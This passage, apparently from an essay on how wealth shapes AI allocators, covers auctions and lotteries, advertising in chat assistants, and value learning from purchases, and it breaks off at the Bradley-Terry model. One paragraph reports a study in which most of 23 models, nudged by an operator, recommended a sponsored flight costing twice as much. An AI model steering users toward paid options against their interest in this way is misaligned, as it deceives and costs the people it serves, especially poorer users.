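Sharp income limits discourage people from earning more than any other kind of limit does. Hemel points to President Biden's 2022 plan to cancel $10,000 of student debt for single borrowers with incomes below $125,000, which the Supreme Court struck down. At the limit, one more dollar of income would have cost a borrower $10,000. The plan used past incomes, so borrowers could not earn less to qualify, but they might have earned less in future if they expected similar plans. An allocator that reserved valuable benefits for people below a fixed income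 would have the same fault. Weights that fall gradually as income rises avoid it.

### Who would compensate an AI system's users

Kaplow and Shavell were writing about courts and a national income tax, so applying their premises to AI systems is an inference. The premises best fit a public allocator in a single country. If a health service uses AI to assign clinic appointments, the government that runs the service can also tax Ana and help Ben. But it would need to know who was losing. Kaplow and Shavell want analysts to keep studying how legal rules affect different income groups so that tax policy can take those effects into account. For an allocator, this would mean publishing how the benefits are divided among income groups.

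The premises don't fit a global platform. Suppose Ana lives in Britain, Ben lives in Kenya, and the platform gives the benefit to Ana. Only Britain can tax Ana, and only Kenya can cut Ben's taxes, so step two requires an agreement between the two governments. Kaplow and Shavell make an exception for cases where no income tax is available for redistribution. Weisbach thinks redistributive legal rules might have been best in the United States between 1895 and 1913, when a federal income tax was unconstitutional. On the same reasoning, the case for weighting offers is stronger on a global platform than in a national health service. Hendren's weights wouldn't help set the numbers, because they come from one country's tax schedule.

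A private operator can't tax anyone, but it can vary its fees, which resemble an excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity). Kaplow and Shavell rank an excise tax below an income tax but above an inefficient rule. Suppose a platform gives Ana the benefit, charges her £300 for it and takes £300 off Ben's fees. She is £200 better off and he is £300 better off. If the platform had used weights and given Ben the benefit, she would have gained nothing and he would have gained only £200.

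A platform has much less room to redistribute than a government. Ana can move to a competitor that doesn't charge her extra. Ben can't save £300 on a service that costs him £50 a year, and if the platform pays him cash instead, it has to check incomes and stop people from opening extra accounts. In a marketplace, sellers who know that the platform is subsidising Ben could also take back part of his discount by charging him more. Kaplow and Shavell note that rules rarely redistribute between people who have a contract, because prices adjust.

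The operator may also prefer to keep the money. In the three-step argument, the government collects the £300 surplus and shares it out, whereas a company that charges Ana £300 does not have to give Ben any of it. Its managers could cite Kaplow and Shavell to defend going by the highest offer, but they would then have to say who will compensate Ben.

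## When a price finds the person who gains most

An allocator that sells to the highest bidder does little harm if the highest bids come from the people who would gain most. This depends on how much need and income vary among bidders, and on whether the poorer bidders are also the needier ones.

### Ten places and twenty applicants

Suppose an allocator has ten places on a course of physiotherapy and twenty applicants. Ten of them earn £100,000, like Ana, and ten earn £20,000, like Ben. Half of each group have a high need and would gain 3 units of utility from a place, while the other half would gain 1 unit. If a unit is 0.001 on the utility scale used so far and η = 1, each unit is worth 0.1% of a person's income, and the applicants bid as follows:

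| | High need (3 units) | Low need (1 unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Earning £100,000 | £300 | £100 |
| Earning £20,000 | £60 | £20 |

The ten highest bids all come from the richer group, since even its low-need members offer £100. The auction therefore selects applicants by income, regardless of need, and yields (5 × 3) + (5 × 1) = 20 units. A lottery would also yield 20 on average, because the average applicant gains 2 units. Giving the places to the ten people with high need would yield 30.

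Now suppose a place is worth 10 units to people with high need. They bid £1,000 in the richer group and £200 in the poorer one. Low-need applicants in the richer group bid only £100, so the auction picks exactly the ten neediest people. With η = 1, a needier person in Ben's group outbids a less needy one in Ana's only if the gap in need is larger than the fivefold gap in income. With η = 1.6, the value Acland prefers, the gap in need would have to be more than thirteenfold, so 10 units would not be enough.

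Finally, suppose high need is worth 3 units again, but seven of the poorer applicants have high need and only three of the richer ones do. The richer group still wins every place, and most of the winners now have low need.

| | Auction | Lottery, on average | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High need worth 3, equally common in both groups | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| High need worth 10, equally common in both groups | 100 | 55 | 100 |
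| High need worth 3, more common in the poorer group | 16 | 20 | 30 |

### What the revenue could buy

These totals don't include the money winners pay. Suppose everyone bids honestly and each winner pays the lowest winning bid. In the first case that bid is £100, so the auction raises £1,000. Each payment takes 1 unit from a richer winner, which leaves the applicants with 10 units in total, half of what they would get from a free lottery.

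If the operator shares the £1,000 equally among all twenty applicants, each receives £50. That is worth 0.5 units to someone in Ana's group and 2.5 units to someone in Ben's, or 30 units altogether. The total rises to 40, which is more than any free allocation of the places could give the applicants. The auction matches the lottery once the operator returns a third of the revenue to the applicants. In the third case, where the auction allocates the places badly, the operator has to return just under half.

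The payments matter even when the auction selects the right people. If high need is worth 10 units, the lowest winning bid is £200, and paying it cancels out the five poorer winners' entire gain. Unless the applicants get some of the revenue back, they keep only 40 of the 100 units, compared with the 55 they would have kept from a free lottery.

### Prices against equal shares

Weitzman compared selling a divisible good at a single market price with giving everyone an equal share. He assumed that supply is fixed and that need is unrelated to income. In his ideal, each person gets what they would buy if everyone had the same income, which is the average share plus an adjustment for need, ε. He measured each system by the average squared distance between what people get and this ideal.

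Equal shares ignore need, so their loss is the variance of need, V(ε). Under a price, purchases do respond to need, but people with a high marginal utility of income, λ, buy too little and people with a low one buy too much. That loss is B²p²V(λ), where p is the price that matches demand to supply and B is the constant from his demand formula. The advantage of the price is therefore

V(ε) − B²p²V(λ).

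Selling a good at a market price works better than giving everyone an equal share when people's needs differ widely. Equal shares are favoured by wide differences in income, and also by a higher market price, because differences in income then have more effect on what people buy.

An analyst can apply this result without measuring utility. On Weitzman's assumptions, the two terms add up to the total variance in purchases, so a price is better if more than half of that variance remains among people with the same income. For physiotherapy, a price is better if income explains 40% of the variance in how much people buy, and equal shares are better if it explains 60%. But the test can favor prices too much when poorer people need the good more, because their need raises their purchases while their poverty lowers them, and income then seems to explain less of the variance than it does.

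Weitzman left the revenue out of his analysis, but warned that what happens to it "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He noted that it matters whether the money goes to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. He also accepted that letting people sell their rations would make everyone better off, although the good might then fail to reach the people who need it most.

By Bar-Gill's measure, someone in Ana's group can outbid someone in Ben's who would gain almost five times as much. Bids can therefore reveal a tenfold difference in need between the two groups, but not a threefold one.

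Bar-Gill trusts individual bids more when the people who benefit also bear the cost. The winners of an auction pay £100, but only to outbid somebody else, because the ten places already exist. The case for following bids is stronger when supply can grow to meet demand, because the price then covers the cost of another place. When supply is fixed, the case depends much more on where the revenue goes.

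If the places were on a training course that raised people's earnings, the winners could bid more for the next course. Bar-Gill argues that inequality can grow over time in this way, and that people might borrow against their future wealth to win the first round.

### Mixing a price with a lottery

An allocator can sell some places and give away the rest by lottery. Suppose it offers a guaranteed place for £200. A high-need applicant in Ana's group values a place at £300 and would have a one in three chance in the lottery, so she will pay up to £200 for certainty. A low-need applicant in her group will pay only about £67. Five people therefore buy places, and the other fifteen enter a lottery for the remaining five.

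| | If the revenue is lost | If all twenty applicants share it |
|---|---|---|
| Auction at £100 | 10 | 40 |
| Free lottery | 20 | 20 |
| Guaranteed places at £200, lottery for the rest | 13.3 | 43.3 |

Both paid schemes raise £1,000, but the mixture allocates the places better because it keeps low-need richer applicants from buying places ahead of everyone in Ben's group. It is also better than the free lottery if the £1,000 does at least 6.7 units of good, and returning the money to the richer group alone would do 10 units.

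In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) worked out when such mixtures are best in a market where a planner cannot see how much each buyer or seller values the good or money. If one side of the market is poorer than the other, the planner should set a gap between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive, and give the surplus to the poorer side. If inequality within one side is large and people's choices reveal it, price controls may be best, even though some people who want to trade won't be able to. In the paper's 2018 draft, the economists warned that paying people whether or not they trade attracts newcomers who only want the payment. If twenty more people applied for physiotherapy to collect a share of the £1,000, the £50 would shrink to £25.

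Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, analysed a problem closer to that of an allocator. A designer has a fixed supply of things that differ in quality, and everyone agrees on which are better. The designer sees each person's "label", such as an income bracket, and can learn their willingness to pay, but can't see how much good an extra pound would do them. Asking wouldn't help, because everyone would give whatever answer got them the best deal. The result depends on what a pound of revenue is worth:

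- If a pound does more good in the hands of an average member of the group than as revenue, and everyone in the group wants the good, the designer should give some of the lowest-quality items away free by lottery to the people who offer least.
- If a pound of revenue does at least as much good, selling to the highest bidders is best unless low offers are a strong sign that people are badly off.

If the designer can pay a group cash, it should never give everything to that group free. In one example with cash payments, the lottery covers at most about 20% of the items when a pound of revenue is worth as much as a pound to the group, and at most about 10% when revenue is worth twice as much. Akbarpour and colleagues expect ordinary markets to be best in many settings, perhaps most, even for a designer who cares a lot about inequality.

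How to interpret a low offer also depends on the kind of good. If one person offers $500,000 for a house and another offers $50,000, the second is probably poorer. If one offers $10 for a cinema ticket and another offers $1, the second probably just wants to see the film less. Physiotherapy would fall somewhere in between, and an allocator would need income data to know where.

These models take taxes as given, so a defender of Kaplow and Shavell could say that a good income tax would make the lottery unnecessary. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025) let the planner choose both the income tax and the market rules. They find that the planner should leave markets alone if people's tastes are unrelated to their earning ability and affect neither how much an extra pound is worth to them nor how much priority they deserve.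 If any of these conditions fails, intervening in the market can help even alongside the best possible income tax.

Their example is health care. Someone with a low income and a serious illness spends little on care compared with what they need, and an extra pound matters more to them than to a healthy person on the same income. An income tax can't distinguish between the two. A subsidy for small amounts of care reaches the person who is ill, and a tax on large amounts can help pay for it. The full solution comes from a very simple model in which people earn either one fixed income or nothing, so it is better evidence that such policies can help than of how large they should be.

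### When an allocator can predict income

A system that knows incomes can do better than any scheme in the table. If it multiplies the bids from Ben's group by five, £60 becomes £300 and £20 becomes £100. Need then determines the ranking, and the places yield the full 30 units. The allocator could instead charge everyone 0.2% of their income, which is £200 for Ana's group and £40 for Ben's. Only the ten people with high need would buy. The sales would raise £1,200, and sharing that equally would bring the total to 46 units.

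A third method doesn't require a value for η. The allocator sets aside five places for each income group and holds a separate auction for each. Within a group, the people with greater need bid more, so this also yields 30. But the allocator has to choose the right split. If seven poorer applicants and three richer ones have high need, an even split yields only 26, because two low-need richer applicants get places while two high-need poorer ones miss out. Akbarpour and colleagues argue more generally that the more a label reveals, the less the remaining differences in bids have to do with poverty. Even among people with the same income, though, a low bid could come from someone with poor health or poor job prospects.

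Multiplying bids to adjust for wealth is harder when the benefit is large. Bar-Gill pairs a poorer person with a richer one and calculates the multiplier that would raise the poorer person's offer to what someone with wealth midway between them would pay. For people at the 30th and 70th percentiles, the multiplier is 7.85 for small benefits and 24.64 for the largest. An allocator would therefore have to predict how much each person would benefit as well as what they own.

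Some predictions will be wrong. Suppose the system charges 0.2% of predicted income and puts one person in five in the wrong group, regardless of need. One high-need applicant in Ben's group is wrongly quoted £200, which he can't justify paying, and a low-need applicant in Ana's group gets his place for £40. The total falls only from 30 to 28, but he bears most of the loss. He could appeal by showing a payslip, but she has no reason to report the mistake in her favour.

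The £160 discount also gives people in Ana's group a reason to look poor. If the system guesses incomes from postcodes, phones or shopping habits, people may learn which of these signals to change, and those with capable AI agents will probably learn fastest. Tax records are harder to fake. Resale is another risk, as it is with tokens, because Ben could buy a place for £40 and sell it to Ana for £100.

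Predicting need directly would avoid some of this, but a system trained on past spending could repeat the mistake of the health-cost algorithm. Better predictions also require more private information, such as medical histories, debts and family circumstances. Using income brackets requires much less, but it treats everyone within a bracket alike.

Income tax and private competitors also limit what the clinic can charge. Doligalski and colleagues show that income-based prices and income taxes both reduce people's incentive to earn. If the tax already takes as much from high earners as it can without making them stop work, the clinic has no room to charge them more for physiotherapy. It has some room if the tax is lower. *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) analyses a planner who controls only part of a market while everyone can also buy privately. If a private physiotherapist charges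 £150, Ana won't pay the public clinic £200, however accurately it has predicted her income.

### Sellers with the same predictions

A company that can predict income and need may use the predictions to raise its profits. If it knew exactly what each applicant would pay, it would sell all ten places to the richer group, charging five people £300 and five people £100. It would make £2,000, and the applicants would be no better off than if there were no places.

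*Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) gives the more hopeful argument that sellers can charge more to people who will pay more and offer discounts to people who could not otherwise afford the product, as long as the lower price covers the cost. This works for software or train seats that would otherwise go unsold. It doesn't work for the ten places, because selling one to Ben for £60 means not selling it to Ana for £100. The paper also reports that the UK's Office of Fair Trading could not conclude whether personalised pricing was generally good or bad for consumers, because the effects depended too much on the market.

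Competition should limit what sellers can take, but it may weaken if they all use similar algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms and proves that consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more alike. Firms with similar predictions are more likely to quote the same price, and customers gain from having different prices to choose between. The result is theoretical and doesn't separate rich customers from poor ones. Someone in Ben's position would need evidence of what people on low incomes actually pay under such systems, and neither argument provides it.

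### Language models as allocators

Some organisations may skip prices and ask a language model who should get what. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on problems that earlier researchers had given to people. In one type, the model had to divide a few objects, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. People often chose the most equal outcome. The models rarely did, and when money was available, only GPT-4o used it to reduce inequality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured equal outcomes when they could pick from a list of options instead of working one out, so difficulty with the calculation may partly explain why they rarely chose them before.

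Hosseini and Khanna calculated each person's utility as the value of their objects plus the money they received, so a pound counted the same for everyone, as it does in an unweighted total. Their experiment shows how the models handled inequality in what people received, but not whether the models would adjust a bid for the bidder's income.

More recent models may behave differently. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared a broad set of models with people on matched scenarios. The models preferred stricter standards of fairness than people did but also acted more selfishly, and their answers changed with how the researchers framed the information. The study asked for first-person judgments, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding about models that divide things among other people.

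Models may also be reluctant to use lotteries. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked several models to choose between patients who needed a transplant. Unlike people, the models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. An allocator with this habit would rank two applicants even when it had no good reason to prefer either, and if it relied on some small sign of wealth, the same people would lose each time. Dickerson and colleagues found that training on a few examples often brought the models closer to people's choices. Han and colleagues had less success with the data available for their scenarios.

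A model's rankings can also be inconsistent. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek compare homeless households, and emergency patients, two at a time. They then checked for circles, in which a model puts the first person above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Their score for consistency is

ζ = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number).

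With twenty applicants there are 190 pairs to compare and at most 330 circles, and a model that chose at random from each pair would score about 0.14 on average. Pokharel and colleagues also measured whether a model produced the same ranking when they repeated the process. Llama had the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs. A clinic that checked only one measure could therefore choose a model that does badly on the other.

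Neither measure can detect a bias that a model applies consistently. If a model always put people from Ana's group first, and ranked the people within each group the same way every time, it would get a perfect score on both.

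## What happens when bids and revenue rank recommendations

A recommender can favour people with money even without income data, because sellers have a good idea of what their customers spend and bid for a place on those customers' screens.

### How an advertising auction ranks adverts

When someone opens a page with space for an advert, the platform holds an auction for the space in a fraction of a second. Advertisers usually bid an amount per click. Most showings don't lead to a click, so the platform multiplies each bid by the click rate it predicts:

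value of a showing = bid per click × predicted click rate.

Suppose a cruise company bids £4 a click and the platform expects 2% of viewers to click. A bicycle repair shop bids £1, and the platform expects 5% to click. The platform expects to earn 8p each time it shows the cruise advert and 5p each time it shows the repair advert, so it shows the cruise advert, although far more viewers are interested in the repairs.

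The platform collects 8p a showing if winners pay what they bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to keep its place, so the cruise company would pay £2.50 a click, which brings in 5p a showing.

Platforms also adjust the ranking for quality. Google's *About Ad Rank* describes a score that combines the bid with the expected click rate, the advert's relevance and the page it leads to. Advertisers with better adverts can pay less per click, and poor adverts may not appear at all. Google's *Ad Rank* also includes the viewer's location, device and other "user signals" in its definition. Facebook has instead added points for the viewer's experience to the value of the bid. To win, the repair shop needs a quality score more than 1.6 times the cruise company's if quality multiplies the bid, or a quality advantage worth more than 3p if quality is added to it.

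### Whose money a bid reflects

The £4 is the cruise company's money, but the company expects to get it back from viewers. The most it can afford to bid is

bid per click = chance that a click leads to a sale × profit on the sale.

If one click in 50 leads to a cruise booking with a profit of £200, a click is worth £4 to the cruise seller. If one click in ten leads to a repair with a profit of £10, a click is worth £1 to the repair shop. Over 10,000 showings, the cruise advert would sell four cruises and the repair advert 50 repairs. The cruise advert would win the auction because four cruises make a profit of £800, compared with £500 for the 50 repairs.

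Viewers' spending power raises the profits that bids reflect, but so do high margins and weak competition. Bids also leave out what buyers gain. If Ben would have paid up to £60 for a repair that costs him £30, the shop's bid reflects its £10 profit but not his £30 gain.

Whether Ana's money affects what Ben sees depends on how well the platform can tell them apart. Suppose half the viewers are like Ana and half are like Ben:

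| Value of a showing | To a viewer like Ana | To a viewer like Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise advert | 16p | 0p | 8p |
| Repair advert | 2p | 8p | 5p |

If the platform uses the averages, Ben sees a cruise he can't afford because Ana might book it. If it predicts each person's response separately, Ana sees the cruise and Ben sees the repairs, and the average value of a showing rises from 8p to 12p. Better predictions help Ben here, but a seller might use the same predictions to charge him more. Ana's money still counts for more whenever the platform makes one choice for everybody, such as which version of its ranking model to keep.

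### Adverts that reached the cheaper audience

Being worth a lot to advertisers can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a public training scheme can afford to bid 10p per showing. It outbids the repair shop for Ben's attention but not the cruise company for Ana's, so only Ben hears about the training.

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported a case of this in 2019. They studied a Facebook advert for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was meant to reach men and women alike. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that younger women were expensive to advertise to because other advertisers compete heavily for them. They found the same pattern on other large advertising platforms.

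Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran their own Facebook adverts, also in a 2019 study, and found that both the budget and Facebook's guess about who would respond skewed the audience. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, which fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation. With identical targeting, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. Delivery was still skewed when the researchers made the images so transparent that software could detect them but people could not, so Facebook must have been predicting responses from the image itself.

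Some of that skew might have reflected qualifications. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested this with ads for pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but different proportions of men and women, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's ad audiences skewed in line with the jobs' existing gender proportions, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

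Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice to reduce demographic differences in how it delivered housing adverts. Imana and colleagues tested the resulting system in a 2025 study. The differences shrank, but advertisers paid more to reach each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement let Meta pass the cost of fairer delivery on to advertisers, and perhaps to people looking for a home.

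These audits compared people by gender and race, not income. They support the idea that the price advertisers pay to reach someone affects which opportunities that person sees, but they don't show whether poorer people see better or worse adverts overall.

### Auctions over the words of an answer

A chatbot can give a single answer where a search page has room for several adverts. Some researchers have therefore designed auctions in which bids influence the text of the answer.

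In an early design for writing adverts, by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, each advertiser submits a bid and its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next word. One way to combine them is to average the probabilities, weighted by the bids. Suppose a resort and an airline share an advert. The resort's model gives the word "beach" an 80% chance of coming next, and the airline's gives it 20%. With equal bids, the chance is 50%. If the resort bids £3 and the airline £1, it is

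(3 × 80% + 1 × 20%) ÷ 4 = 65%.

The system picks a word, then repeats the process for the next one. Advertisers don't have to put a value on every possible text. As long as a higher bid always moves the result towards the bidder's model, the designers can use a form of second-price payment. The preferences in this theory are the advertisers'. Readers submit no model or bid, so what Ben wants matters only as far as an advertiser expects to profit from it.

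Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken brought readers in indirectly in 2024. In their design, the system generates several candidate answers, and advertisers report how much each is worth to them. It then chooses among them at random, with the aim of making

chance of an answer ∝ its original chance × e^(V ÷ τ),

where V is the answer's total value to the advertisers. The original chance comes from a model that ignores the bids, and τ determines how strongly the system resists moving away from it.

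Suppose the model would recommend a cheap hotel 80% of the time and an expensive one 20% of the time. A recommendation is worth 50p to the cheap hotel and £2 to the expensive one. If τ is £1, the expensive hotel's chance rises from 20% to 53%. If τ is £5, it rises only to 25%.

Under these payments, advertisers do best by reporting their values honestly. The more candidates the system generates, the closer it gets to maximizing its objective, which is the advertisers' total gains minus a penalty for departing from the original answers. The penalty protects readers if the original model served them well. But the penalty is the same for Ana and Ben, even though paying for the expensive hotel would hurt Ben more.

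Later designs balance the two sides differently. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the language model itself to produce answers that score well on a combination of advertiser value and user experience. The model receives the bids and the user's profile, and its training relies on advertising measures such as click rates. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of an answer and lets ordinary content compete with the adverts, so a segment may contain no advert. It aims to maximise expected revenue while preserving the answer's quality. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) mentions other approaches, including one in which advertisers bid for changes to a neutral text.

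### Paid placement in assistants in late 2026

The assistants people use have taken a more conventional approach. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared their policies in May and found that providers had adapted existing systems for selling ad impressions and clicks. In October, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google had since extended its adverts.

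| Assistant | Where adverts appear | What the provider says |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below answers, on the Free and Go plans | Adverts are labelled and don't influence answers |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries within the summary | Google's existing auction systems rank them |
| Google AI Mode | Alongside answers, and after follow-up questions in the US | Clear labels distinguish them from ordinary results |
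| Microsoft's assistant | Apart from the answer | Adverts are separate from ordinary responses |
| Claude | Nowhere | Advertisers don't influence answers |

Google's Gemini may be the next assistant to carry adverts. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job listing suggests the company plans adverts based on users' conversations.

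OpenAI has published the most detail. Its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. The system uses the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, some of the user's earlier activity. The guide says the system is meant to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but gives no formula for weighing the two.

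OpenAI's account of how it chooses adverts changed in 2026. In February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) told users that if several advertisers matched a chat, the most relevant would come first, and it didn't mention bids. At the time, advertisers paid each time an advert was shown. In May, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced bids per click. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases. What a user can afford is more relevant to a system that predicts purchases than to one that only counts showings.

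In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts would not influence answers and that it would put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The engineering described in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) fits the first promise. A language model reads the chat and nominates adverts, an auction tool sets their placement and price, and the system that writes the answers runs on separate models and code.

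This separation should stop a cruise company from buying a sentence in an answer, but revenue could still affect answers more gradually. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of ChatGPT and kept the one that earned more from adverts. It might end up with a version that steers conversations towards shopping, even though no advertiser had influenced any particular answer. Keeping the advertising system separate would not prevent this, although the promise to put trust ahead of revenue would rule it out.

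Adverts are also moving closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to a business's agent after clicking an advert. In October, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced visual adverts that appear while ChatGPT is making an image.

Experiments show that an operator can influence the answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. Paying double would hurt Ben more than Ana. *Just Ask for a Table* also found that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models, but users have to know to ask for one.

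Shopping agents can hide paid placement more thoroughly than search results can. In *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) point out that people searching Amazon can scroll past the sponsored listings, while those who send an agent get a short list and can't see what it left out or whether a seller paid to be on it. Agents that bargain for users would have the same conflict of interest if sellers paid them.

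### Revenue, time and stated benefit

A platform could rank what it shows by something other than revenue. Many have used the time people spend, and some ask people what they found worthwhile. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent.

The revenue a platform earns from a person is the time they spend on it multiplied by what advertisers pay per hour. Suppose Ana uses a platform for one hour a day, at 50p an hour, and Ben uses it for three hours, at 10p an hour. A change that lengthens everyone's visits by 10% adds 6 minutes and 5p from Ana, and 18 minutes and 3p from Ben.

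| Ranking by | Who counts for more | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | People who spend a lot, especially on profitable products | Benefits that nobody can sell |
| Time spent | People with time to spare, or who find it hard to stop | Help that saves people time |
| Stated benefit | People who answer surveys and give extreme ratings | People who don't answer |

Ranking by time removes the direct effect of spending power, but it doesn't reliably favour poorer people. If Ben had two jobs and only 20 minutes a day to spare, he would count for less than Ana on both measures. Time is also a poor guide to benefit, because an assistant that finds Ben the right form in one minute has done more for him than one that takes ten.

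Similar doubts apply to clicks, replies and other signs of engagement. In an experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that people did not prefer the political posts that its engagement-based ranking chose for them. Asking people directly avoids this problem, but it can bring back a bias towards the rich if richer people are more likely to respond. If 20% of people like Ana answer a survey and only 5% of people like Ben do, her group has four times as much influence as his, even if the groups are the same size. The platform could correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that respond less often, provided it knows which groups people belong to.

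### What advertising pays for

The main defence of advertising is that it funds a service Ben can use for free. If advertisers pay a lot to reach Ana, they help fund Ben's use too. A fixed fee, such as the $8 a month that OpenAI charges for its Go plan in the United States, would be harder on him than on Ana. Communicate, a marketing publication, cites research in which about four in five people were willing to accept adverts in return for free access to AI.

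That subsidy works only while Ana sees the adverts. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans have none, so the users advertisers would pay most to reach can pay to avoid adverts. Ben can turn adverts off on the Free plan, but he then gets fewer messages a day.

The sums were also small in August 2026. OpenAI's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, at the rate of that time, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 a year for each user, compared with $96 for a Go subscription. The average understates what advertisers pay for the people who see adverts, since it includes subscribers and countries that had none. Advertising had grown by October, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counted 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers to date. But at $1 a user, either free use costs OpenAI very little or most of the money for it comes from elsewhere.

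This defence justifies carrying adverts, but a platform can do that without letting the highest bid win. Suppose it gives the repair advert twice the quality score of the cruise advert. The repair shop now wins by 10 to 8 and, under the second-price rule, pays 80p a click, or 4p a showing. The platform would have earned 5p a showing from the cruise company, so it gives up 1p to show the advert that more viewers want.

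Quality scores limit the influence of money, but the cruise company can win the space back by bidding more than £5. The scores also measure how well an advert fits the viewer, not how much good it does. An expensive loan might seem highly relevant to Ben in a month when he can't pay his rent.

A platform under pressure to earn more could recover the lost penny by giving quality less weight, and users would probably not notice. Communicate reports a similar warning from Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, that commercial incentives could erode the company's early safeguards, as she thinks they did at Facebook. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* suggests that regulators require regular independent audits and separate the teams that optimise adverts from those that align the models.

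Outsiders could already do some of this. Ali and colleagues studied Facebook by buying adverts, and businesses can now buy adverts in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives advertisers only aggregate figures, so an auditor could not see who had viewed an advert. But advertisers can target adverts by area, so an auditor could place the same adverts in rich and poor districts with the same bids, and compare how many people each one reached and at what price.

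## How value learners take in wealth from their data

Money's role in an advertising auction is easy to see because advertisers state their bids. A value learner may never receive a bid, but wealth can still influence what it learns through what people buy and which people supply its training data.

### Learning from purchases

Economists usually model a purchase as a comparison of utilities. A buyer gains v from the product and loses α for every pound they pay:

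net gain from buying = v − α × price + noise.

Here α is the marginal utility of income, and the noise stands for passing influences such as mood or distraction. A learner can infer from purchases how much someone would pay to avoid a wait, but it has to multiply that amount by α to find out how much the person minds waiting.

Suppose Ana would pay at most £20 to avoid an hour on hold, and Ben would pay at most £4.

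| What the learner assumes about α | Ana's loss from waiting | Ben's loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ 50,000 for everyone | 0.0004 | 0.00008 |
| 1 ÷ the person's income | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

A learner that uses one rate for everyone infers that Ana minds waiting five times as much as Ben. If it ran the phone queue, it would keep four people like Ben on hold for an hour to spare Ana the same wait. If the rate is instead inversely proportional to income (η = 1), the learner infers that they mind equally. With η = 1.4, it would infer that Ben minds almost twice as much as Ana.

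The £20 and the £4 fit all three conclusions. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the defining challenge of econometrics as this kind of problem, in which the data can't distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Engineers, by contrast, typically take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it. Wealth weighting can go unnoticed if engineers treat a number estimated from purchases as the objective and nobody asks which α produced it.

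Varying the price gives the learner more information. Suppose the noise is the same size for Ana and Ben, and large enough that each pays 73% of the time at half their maximum price. Ana's rate falls from 73% to 27% as the price rises from £10 to £30. Ben's falls by the same amount as the price rises from £2 to £6. A pound evidently matters five times as much to Ben as to Ana, and the learner can work this out without knowing anyone's income.

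But that replaces an assumption about money with the assumption that both people's choices are equally noisy. If Ben watches his spending closely and chooses more consistently than Ana, his rate might fall from 73% to 27% between £3 and £5. A learner that still assumed equal noise would conclude that a pound matters ten times as much to Ben as to Ana, and that he minds waiting twice as much as she does.

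If the price never changes, the learner can't compare rates in this way. It may mistake Ben's lack of money for a lack of interest, as in the earlier example of benefits on sale at £300.

Even the right α would leave other problems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan et al., 2025) argues that observed choices mix people's values with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and that the choices alone cannot show which is which. For example, correcting Ben's purchases for his income would not show whether he bought a lottery ticket out of hope or habit.

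### Comparisons without money

Chatbot developers rely heavily on data that involves no prices. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and use their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

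chance of choosing X over Y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of X − score of Y))).

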